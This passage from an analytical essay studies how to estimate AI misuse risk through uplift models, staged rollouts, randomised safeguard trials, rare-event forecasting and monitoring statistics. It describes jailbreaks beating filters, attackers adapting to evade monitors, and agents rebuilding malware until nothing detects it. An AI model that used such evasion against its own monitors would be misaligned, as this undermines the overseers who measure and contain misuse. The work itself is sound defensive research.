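| 10% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
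| 20% | 1.3 | 4.4 | 17.3 |

The estimates run from 0.6 to 17.3. In the worst case, each response increases the other until every attacker has the jailbreak. If all nine cases were equally likely, the average uplift would be 3.8, and half of that would come from the worst case. A developer that reported only the middle of the range would leave out most of the expected harm.

The number of newcomers has the clearest effect on the decision. With 20 newcomers per percentage point, the public release stays below the limit of 1.5 in every row, and with 200 it does so in none. If 10% of attackers have a shared jailbreak for every 100 attempts, the decision reverses at about 62 newcomers per percentage point. That threshold rises to about 167 if nobody shares and falls to 30 if sharing is twice as common. So the developer should first find out how strongly better odds attract new attackers.

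*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is unusual in quantifying how attempts respond to better odds of success. Its model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the share of attacks that become epidemics and the number of people who would die. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%. Righetti assumes that people would notice their better odds, and so doubles the share of capable graduates who try. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

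Recalculating from Righetti's central values gives about 1.1%, or 0.7% if people's willingness to try stays the same. A model that held behaviour fixed would have missed much of the increase. The assumed response is fairly weak, because an elevenfold rise in success only doubles willingness. If attempts in the invented example were no more sensitive than this, the public release would attract about 17 newcomers instead of 50. That is about 34 per percentage point, low enough for the release to pass unless sharing is common.

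The doubling is based on judgement rather than measurement, and Righetti's 90% range for the final risk runs from 0.15% to 13%. Righetti considers it especially hard to estimate what share of people would try, because the public record misses attempts that failed early and attackers may copy each other. The report suggests formally linking the chance of success to the number of attempts in future models.

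### What other models let vary

The most detailed model of cyberattacks also lets the number of attackers change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing to state espionage. For each, it estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts supplied estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and a language model playing five different experts supplied estimates for the other eight kinds.

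The human experts disagreed much more about the quantities that depend most on behaviour (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage) than about the chances of success. The language model's estimates of the chances were close to the experts', but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

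Murray and colleagues used two kinds of sensitivity analysis. Shapley values divide the total change in risk among the inputs. Because the inputs multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its growth. For example, if attempts rise by half and the chance of success doubles, risk triples, and the method attributes 37% of the increase to attempts. Borgonovo indices measure how much the distribution of total risk would shift if one input were known. No input was the main driver in every scenario, and all of them contributed similarly to the uncertainty. In these models, measuring one input well would still leave the total very uncertain.

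They left out defenders' reactions, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster. They also left out safeguards, because determined attackers could bypass most of them at the time. They suggest adding safeguards later by multiplying risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That would be simpler than Clymer and colleagues' model, but it would not distinguish an attacker with four weeks from one with forty.

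Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, focus on how widely the developer releases a model. They multiply an estimate of the harm AI adds to cybercrime by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. For a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, their central inputs imply that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

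The permitted exposure of 1.5% depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end of that range, the permitted exposure rises to about 7.5%. Public access exceeds the limit across the whole range, but whether restricted access does depends on the inputs. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would check how often false identities pass, how often criminals take over accounts and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

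Asking forecasters to estimate the final risk avoids modeling each response separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts do a key laboratory task. In that scenario, it fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their model weights closed and guarded against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

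These experts could account for attackers' reactions without writing an equation, and they still expected the measures to remove about 90% of the added risk. But the forecast combines several measures, so it can't show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone. Forecasters also don't expect risk to rise in proportion to skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak.

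### How far to trust a toy model

Clymer and colleagues advise particular caution when a safety case is sensitive to the details of the uplift model, which they call a toy. In the invented example, changing the number of newcomers per percentage point from 100 to 20 lowers the uplift from 2.2 to 0.9, which makes an unacceptable release acceptable. A developer that wants to release could choose 20 in good faith, since there are no data showing it is wrong.

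Each behavioural response added to the estimate needs another uncertain input, but leaving a response out amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a poor one. Outside experts could choose the ranges before anyone sees the red team's results, so that nobody can adjust them to justify a release. The developer would then report the whole table and the value at which its decision changes.

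In the invented example, plausible inputs fall on both sides of the limit, so more elaborate calculation won't help much. The developer needs better evidence about the number of newcomers, and it can get some by widening access in steps and watching how misuse changes.

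## Staged rollouts as experiments

A staged rollout releases a system to successively larger or less vetted groups. The delay gives defenders time to fix software or build filters before everyone has the system. Each stage can also show how behaviour changes as access widens, evidence that the uplift estimate lacked.

A developer can gain time by keeping most people out for a while, but learning about behaviour from a staged rollout takes more planning. The developer has to choose an outcome beforehand, such as misuse attempts per 10,000 accounts, and say which result would stop the next stage. It also needs a comparable group that is still waiting for access. If the number of users doubles and misuse attempts triple, attempts per user rise by half. If they also rise by half in the waiting group, the cause is probably something other than the rollout, such as a newly published jailbreak.

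### Rollouts from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Most real rollouts have been designed to gain time. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam. Anyone could download the smallest of four versions in February 2019, and larger ones followed in May, August and November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The stages therefore differed only in which models were available, since the whole public had access at each stage.

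Four research partners studied GPT-2 during its staged release. Cornell researchers found that readers judged hand-picked fake news articles credible about 66% of the time when the second-smallest version wrote them, and about 75% of the time for the two larger versions. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy. It also monitored public forums, where people discussed misuse after the first announcement but had largely lost interest by mid-May. It found no direct misuse, though it admitted that state-backed groups are hard to observe. By the time OpenAI released the largest version, outsiders had published a similar model. OpenAI released each version to everyone on the same day, so it had no comparison group still waiting for access.

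Claude Mythos Preview reached far fewer people. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software.

In a May update, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had also scanned open-source software itself. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious, and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. These figures help show whether defenders were using the delay well, but they don't measure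 misuse.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it acknowledged that it still lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release and said it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic then opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

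OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a lasting tier for defenders, with no public release planned to follow. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* mentions GPT-5.4-Cyber as an early model that vetted security teams received through this tier. They later got a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

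When GPT-5.6 became available to everyone, OpenAI kept the model's most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted members of an access programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sets out the programme's rules. Individuals verify their identity, organisations apply for their teams, and members who don't turn on extra account security lose access to the models best at hacking. OpenAI keeps monitoring members and still blocks the most dangerous requests. The system card's description of the programme gives no misuse rate for members, so outsiders can't tell how well the vetting works.

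The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol had the most experimental aims. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. It released the model to a few customers on 26 June 2026 at the US government's request. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20 and notes that OpenAI had not named them. OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

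The general release came 13 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. According to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of tests, often within hours, and expected to find more after launch. OpenAI had worked to block the ones it knew about. OpenAI also warned that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones and could obstruct harmless users, who could retry a request on a weaker model. But the card's account of the safeguards doesn't report how often they obstructed preview customers.

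### Attackers who can wait

A preview with about 20 trusted customers may reveal that a filter seriously disrupts their work. It can't show how well the filter stops criminals, because the developer selected customers it trusted not to be criminals. The preview would probably turn up no misuse even if the filter were useless.

Attackers who are shut out of a preview can also wait for the public release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that took less than two weeks, a short delay for someone planning a long project. They may practise on other models in the meantime, so the first week of public access could bring attempts that developers saw no sign of during the preview.

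People sometimes gain unauthorised access to a model during a staged rollout. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, having gained access partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group was reportedly not using it for attacks. In 2022, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering it as a hosted service. Developers can learn about their access controls from such incidents, but the incidents shorten the delay that the stage was supposed to provide.

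Red teams can stand in for attackers who are missing from a rollout stage. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, with access to internal information that a criminal wouldn't have. Such teams can find out what a determined expert could do, but because the developer hired them to attack the system, their tests can't be used to estimate how many people will try to do so on their own.

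Another approach is to let real attackers test a safeguard on a model that lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic planned to introduce its new cyber safeguards on a less risky Opus model before releasing any model like Mythos to the public. Attackers would then test the safeguards while they had less to gain from breaking them. However, a weaker model attracts less effort, and someone who finds a good jailbreak may save it for the stronger one.

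### Four ways to compare groups

| Design | What differs between groups | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access tiers | The people and their access | How trusted people use the system | Whether the access or the vetting explains a difference |
| Random share of accounts | Access to the new system | How access changes existing users' behaviour | People who join because of a public release |
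| Groups admitted in random order | The date of access | The effect of access, separate from general trends | Slow changes that appear after everyone has access |
| Safeguard settings varied at random | The protection each user gets | How users respond to that protection | Responses to the safeguard's reputation |

Suppose a developer offers vetted access tiers, and verified users trigger 2 misuse warnings per 10,000 sessions while other users trigger 6. The verified users may be behaving better because they could lose their access, or they may have been more careful to begin with. If more qualified people apply than the developer can admit, it can choose among them by lottery. Qualified applicants who are not selected then form a fair comparison group, although the result applies only to people who would pass the vetting.

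*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. The board could cover a wider range of uses than the developer would choose, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over their criticism. This would make the early group more informative, but the developer would still need a comparison group.

Giving the new system to a random 5% of existing accounts solves the selection problem. The two groups differ only by chance, so a later difference in their behavior, such as how carefully they check answers, probably comes from the new system. But the design can't measure how many newcomers a release attracts, because hardly anyone would sign up for a 5% chance of access. That number was the most important unknown in the uplift example.

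A developer can measure the effect of newcomers by admitting whole groups in random order, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge design. For example, it could divide the world into 40 countries or regions and admit five every two weeks. Suppose misuse attempts rise from 4 to 9 per million inhabitants in regions with access, and from 4 to 6 in those still waiting. Access then accounts for 3 of the 5 extra attempts per million, and the other 2 come from changes that affected all regions. The developer can't make this comparison after the last region joins, so it has to space the steps far enough apart for habits to change.

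Varying the safeguard within a released system is best for studying users' carelessness. The developer could randomly assign users to have no filter, a filter they don't know about, or a filter they know about. In the earlier example of a filter that removed half of an assistant's dangerous errors, these groups would have 40, 20 and 35 harmful errors. The drop from 40 to 20 is the fixed-usage effect, and the rise from 20 to 35 is the users' response. The developer has to observe users of the hidden filter before they notice that the assistant makes fewer mistakes and become less careful.

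None of these designs measures the developer's own response, such as releasing a more capable model sooner. That would require randomising companies, and there are too few of them.

### When one group affects the other

A randomised comparison is reliable only if what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call such effects interference, and with AI safeguards they can bias the result in either direction.

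Suppose a developer has 20,000 accounts and applies a strict filter to half of them. An attacker in the unfiltered half finds a jailbreak that also beats the strict filter, and posts it online. Soon both halves have the same amount of misuse, so the filter appears to do nothing. But if the filter had applied to every account, the attacker might never have found the jailbreak.

Displacement causes the opposite error. Suppose each half would have 100 incidents a month without the filter, and the filter blocks 80 in its half. Forty of the blocked attackers open a new account, land in the unfiltered half and succeed. The developer sees 20 incidents with the filter and 140 without it, and concludes that the filter cuts misuse by 86%. In fact, it has cut the total from 200 to 160, or by only 20%.

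Economists have dealt with the same problem in studies of unemployment. If a programme helps one person get a job that another applicant would otherwise have got, comparing the two makes the programme look good even though employment hasn't changed. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured this effect for a French programme that helped educated young people look for work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then drew lots within each area to decide who would get the offer.

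This method is called randomised saturation. Job seekers without an offer compete with many people who are getting help if they live in an area where 75% were offered it, and with none in a 0% area. If the first group does worse, the programme is displacing people. Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, people who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly from displacing job seekers who hadn't been offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme seemed to have very little net benefit.

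An AI developer could do the same with separate markets. The next example uses the same filter as the last one, in five kinds of market with 20,000 accounts each. Half of the blocked attackers again move to an unfiltered account in their own market, if it has one.

| Share of accounts with the filter | Incidents per 10,000 filtered accounts | Incidents per 10,000 unfiltered accounts | Total incidents in the market |
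|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 200 |
| 25% | 20 | 113 | 180 |
| 50% | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| 75% | 20 | 220 | 140 |
| 100% | 20 | – | 40 |

The displacement appears in the third column as the rise from 100 to 220. The last column gives the net effect within the developer's own system. Covering the last quarter of accounts prevents more incidents than covering the first three quarters, so the results of a partial rollout can be misleading.

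Even the 40 may be too optimistic, because attackers in a fully covered market can switch to another company's model. To detect this, the developer would need a measure that doesn't depend on its own records, such as fraud reports to the police in each market.

Separate markets are also harder to find for attackers than for job seekers. French job seekers mostly look for work near home, but a jailbreak posted in one country works in every other. The design is more practical for studying ordinary users. A developer could take 200 business customers and vary the share of each company's staff whose AI agent has a new filter. If people without the filter check their agent's work less carefully in companies where most colleagues have it, carelessness is spreading to them from those colleagues.

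### No incidents in 10,000 sessions

Early stages are small, and serious misuse is rare. Suppose a developer observes 10,000 sessions and sees no incidents. If each session has an independent chance p of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

p ≈ 3/10,000

At 100 million sessions, that rate would produce 30,000 incidents. The true number could be zero, but the developer can't tell from the early stage alone. To lower the upper bound to 30 incidents, the developer would need 10 million sessions without an incident.

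The calculation is also optimistic. If monitoring detects only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 60,000. Sessions by the same customer also aren't independent. If the 10,000 sessions come from 20 customers, and each customer either causes incidents regularly or never does, the developer has effectively made only 20 observations and can't rule out that 14% of customers regularly cause incidents.

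Most importantly, the bound assumes that later users resemble the early, vetted customers, and collecting more sessions from those customers wouldn't test that assumption. If 1% of public sessions are attempts at misuse and 5% of those succeed, 100 million sessions will produce 50,000 incidents, well above the supposed maximum.

Comparing two groups takes even more data. Suppose 5 in 100,000 accounts are involved in misuse each month, and a new safeguard would halve that rate. The developer would need about 940,000 accounts in each group for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

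### Forecasting what a small test can't show

Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring near misses. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone sends it a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance of compliance for each request in a test set, then used the highest values to predict the highest chance in a much larger set.

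Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

where c and b are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. So −ln Q shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose it is 8 for the worst request in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. It should then be 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. In terms of probability, the worst request succeeds 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures if the developer sent each one once, yet it contains a warning about the 37%.

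Small risks can also add up across many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure the developer.

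A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. A more serious limitation is that the method accounts for growth in the number of requests but not for changes in what people send. Jones and colleagues assumed that the larger set of requests comes from the same source as the smaller one, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from 10,000 sessions to 100 million is a ten-thousandfold increase.

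Before a release, OpenAI forecasts how often the new model will give bad answers by having it write the next answer in recent conversations with an older model and counting the bad ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 in 100,000. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which could still mean hundreds of cases in 100 million messages.

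Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, separated two causes of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4: the simulation didn't perfectly reproduce the real product, and users' conversations had changed since the older model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because of the simulation. With a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

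This is one of the few measurements of how a release changes what ordinary people ask, and the change looks modest. But GPT-5.4 was a small upgrade over its predecessor, and the data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations. The method predicts a rate per message, so it would not detect a rise in the number of messages. OpenAI warns that past conversations may predict poorly after a major product change, and that rare dangers still require red-teaming.

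### Randomising only extra protection

The most direct way to learn what a safeguard does is to switch it off for some accounts at random. This would be hard to defend for a filter that blocks help with weapons. The people who might be hurt aren't users, so they can't agree to take part, and one bad outcome could outweigh everything the developer learned. The objection is much weaker for minor harms, such as a clumsy answer or an unnecessary warning. Developers can also answer some questions with staged dangers, as Anthropic did when it tested whether people would approve a planted command.

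A developer can avoid most of the problem by keeping its normal safeguards for everyone and adding extra protection for a random group. OpenAI can already apply Astra's stricter refusal policy to individual accounts, and with GPT-5.6 it could already move a suspicious account to stricter blocking. It could apply the stricter setting to a random half of the borderline accounts, instead of to every account above some level of suspicion, and see which users give up, keep trying or leave.

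The experiment can also be much smaller if it uses only borderline accounts. If 2% of them would go on to misuse the model, and the stricter setting halves that, about 2,300 accounts in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 940,000 needed for the same test on the general public. The developer would still have to look for people who open a second account, or the stricter setting will seem to stop attackers who have only switched accounts.

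The stricter setting will also block more work by security researchers, who hold some of the borderline accounts, so they need a quick way to appeal. If the developer already has good evidence that the stricter setting prevents serious harm with few drawbacks, it should give that setting to every borderline account. The trial makes sense while the developer doesn't know whether this is true, or when it can't protect everyone at once because, say, it has too few people to review the blocked requests.

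The results would show what the additional layer adds to the existing ones, but not how much harm the existing ones prevent. To estimate that, a developer could randomise the order in which trusted, qualified security professionals get access with fewer filters. This would relax a safeguard only for people who were about to get that access anyway.

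## Post-deployment monitoring as measurement

A staged rollout ends when everyone has access, but the developer keeps monitoring the system for as long as it runs. The main purpose is to catch misuse. Developers also use the records to judge whether their safeguards work, which is harder than it looks, because

detected misuse = actual misuse × chance of detection

Suppose attackers misuse a model 100 times a month and the monitor detects 50% of the cases, so the developer sees 50. A year later, there are 200 cases a month and the monitor detects 20%, so the developer sees 40. The safeguards seem to have cut misuse by a fifth, although it has doubled.

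### How adaptation hides misuse

Attackers' adaptation tends to produce this error. Suppose 50 of the original 100 cases came from careless attackers and 50 from careful ones, and the monitor caught 80% of the careless cases and 20% of the careful ones, for 40 + 10 = 50 detections. The developer bans the people it catches, who are mostly careless. Some of them give up, and others copy the careful attackers' method, which also attracts newcomers as it spreads. Once all 200 monthly cases use this method, the monitor catches 20% of them, or 40.

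Some attackers have automated this kind of learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with links to Russian espionage whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until nothing detected it. The group was evading other companies' products, but anyone who can tell when an account gets banned could test an AI developer's monitor in a similar way.

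A fall from 50 detections to 40 has other possible causes too:

| What happened | Actual cases on this model | Chance of detection | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attackers came and hid better | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Some attackers gave up | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Some attackers moved to another model | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| The developer monitored less | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret, because one person can have many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one repeat offender, a covert influence operation probably from Russia. A banned account can also belong to a victim. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole API keys (the credentials that let a company's software use a model) and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

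The makeup of the banned group can also mislead, because a monitor may catch some kinds of attackers more often than others. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was building offensive tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of these accounts. If the monitor caught 60% of the toolmakers but only 20% of the other attackers, toolmakers would make up about 41% of all attackers.

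### Ten thousand false alarms

Harmful sessions are rare, so most of a monitor's flags can be false even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million monthly sessions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 900 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 1,800 hours a month.

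The same monitor would look very accurate in a typical safeguard test. If half the sessions in the test set were harmful, 99.9% of its flags would be right. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful. A higher false positive rate makes the share of correct flags much lower. With the rates that Zhang and colleagues reported for Claude's assessments of its own conversations (78% caught and 1% wrongly flagged), fewer than 1% of flags would be right at the original base rate.

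The total number of flags is also a poor measure of misuse. If a safeguard cut harmful sessions from 1,000 to 500, the monitor's flags would fall from about 10,900 to 10,450, only 4%. If the false positive rate also rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because more students were asking about computer security, the monitor would raise about 1,000 more false alarms, so total flags would rise even though misuse had halved.

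A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 810 true flags and about 500 false ones remain, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. But the system now catches 81% of harmful sessions instead of 90%. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both flag the same harmless security research, many more false alarms will remain.

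### Reviewing a random sample

To find out how much misuse the monitor misses, the developer has to look at sessions it didn't flag. The simplest way is to have reviewers judge a random sample of all sessions and use the harmful share of the sample to estimate prevalence, the share of all sessions that are harmful. This works whatever tricks attackers use against the monitor, as long as the reviewers can recognise a harmful session.

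Social media companies have for years sampled what people view to estimate the prevalence of harmful content, which is its share of all views. Facebook (2019) compared this to testing air quality by measuring the concentration of pollutants in a sample of air. It preferred prevalence to other measures partly because people sometimes see harmful content that nobody detects or reports. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reported that hate speech made up about 0.05% of what people viewed on the site. Google's *Transparency Report* also gives a prevalence estimate for YouTube, based on reviewers' judgements of a sample of video views.

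Prevalence is harder to estimate when harm is rarer. If 1,000 of 10 million sessions are harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains one harmful session on average and none 37% of the time. The developer would need to review roughly 960,000 sessions to get within about 20% of the true rate.

Weighted sampling reduces the work of measuring how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system for content platforms that samples risky and widely seen items more often, then corrects for this in the estimate. A language model labels the sampled items, and the platform checks the model against examples with trusted labels.

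Suppose a chatbot has 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the 1% with the highest risk scores contain 900 of the harmful ones. The developer reviews 10,000 sessions from this group and 10,000 from the rest. In the high-risk group, reviewers find about 90 harmful sessions, each representing 10, which gives an estimate of 900. In the low-risk group, each reviewed session represents 990. Reviewers usually find no harmful sessions there, but about one time in ten they find one, and the total estimate jumps to about 1,890. The estimate is right on average, but finding nothing in the low-risk group is still consistent with almost 3,000 harmful sessions there, by the same calculation as for an early rollout with no incidents. Attackers who have learned to avoid the monitor will mostly be in that group.

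Reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal at such low rates. Misjudging one harmless session in 1,000 adds about 10,000 false cases to the estimate, ten times the real number. Meta says it may have two people label each item in the samples it uses to check its enforcement, with a third to settle disagreements.

Chatbot sessions can also be harder to judge than posts, because the harm in a hateful post is visible to anyone who views it, while a harmful session may look innocent until somebody uses the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams in which a single message could pass for ordinary flirting. Random review also means that people or programs read thousands of private conversations from users who have done nothing suspicious.

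### Planting known cases

A developer can measure the chance of detection directly by planting harmful sessions and counting how many the monitor catches. If it plants 200 and the monitor catches 120, the detection rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. In the opening example, the developer could have used planted sessions to see the detection rate fall from 50% to 20%, then divided the 40 detections by 0.2 to get the correct total of 200.

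The planted cases have to resemble what attackers currently do. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of last year's attacks but only 10% of a new kind, and half of this month's 1,000 attacks are new. It then catches 500 of them. A developer that plants only old attacks will measure a detection rate of 90% and estimate that there were 556 attacks (500 / 0.9). Tests built from past incidents are especially prone to overstate the detection rate, because someone has already detected those incidents. Red teams can supply newer methods, though they may not think of the ones that attackers use.

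The test should also cover everything that happens after the monitor flags a case. If the monitor flags 90% of planted cases but tired reviewers dismiss a third of those, the overall detection rate is 60%. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may take more care than usual.

### Comparing two detectors

Developers can also estimate the total from the overlap between what two independent detectors find. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

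Suppose one detector finds 60 attackers, another finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. The first detector found 15 of the second one's 50, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all attackers, the total is

60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two detectors have found 95 different attackers, so another 105 have escaped both. The detectors have only 15 in common, so chance alone could put the true total from about 130 to 260.

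The larger danger is that both detectors miss the same people. If another 200 attackers use a method that neither can detect, the true total is 400, but the lists don't change and the estimate stays at 200. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to have this problem. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of misuse make the estimate too high. If one mostly finds malware and the other mostly finds fraud, they might have only 5 attackers in common, and the estimate would be 600. Failing to recognise the same person under two names has the same effect.

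A better second detector would use different evidence. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A bank or a security company may still notice an attacker who fools a classifier. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published a report on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic also found in its Russian espionage case. But if one company investigates because of a tip from the other, the two discoveries aren't independent, and the overlap makes the estimated total too low.

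### Bounties, jailbreak prices and incident reports

Bounty programmes, which pay people to report jailbreaks, provide another outside signal. If valid reports fall from 20 a month to 5 while the reward and the number of participants stay the same, jailbreaks have probably become harder to find. If participants are also leaving, the fall is weak evidence about the safeguard. Some participants may also attack the companies that pay them. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

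The prices criminals charge for jailbreaks could be more informative. If a jailbreak's price rises and sales fall, the safeguard has probably made jailbreaks scarcer. If both rise, more people want one, which should worry the developer. However, sellers lie about what they have, and the owners of the best jailbreaks may keep them for themselves instead of selling them on a public market.

Incident reports can reveal harm that the monitor missed, but they depend on people's willingness to report. If reports rise after a company makes reporting easier, the number of incidents may not have changed. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, note that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The incidents they describe involved models misbehaving rather than criminals misusing them, but reports of both are subject to this problem.

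### What developers measure and publish

Anthropic's Clio is a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps. A language model first extracts facts about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, discards groups with few conversations or users, and summarizes each remaining group. Another model then grades the summaries for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

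Clio's grouping of conversations helps reveal when hundreds of accounts are doing the same strange thing, as in a spam network, but it is less suited to finding rare misuse. If Clio discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations, one of the thresholds *CLIOPATRA* mentions, it may drop a lone attacker's 12 unusual conversations or absorb them into a larger, innocent-looking group. Anthropic has therefore combined Clio with classifiers and with a method that summarises conversations in stages to find accounts it should ban.

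Clio's privacy protections can fail too. *Clio* (2024) warns that personal details might survive if several steps fail together, and that summaries could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

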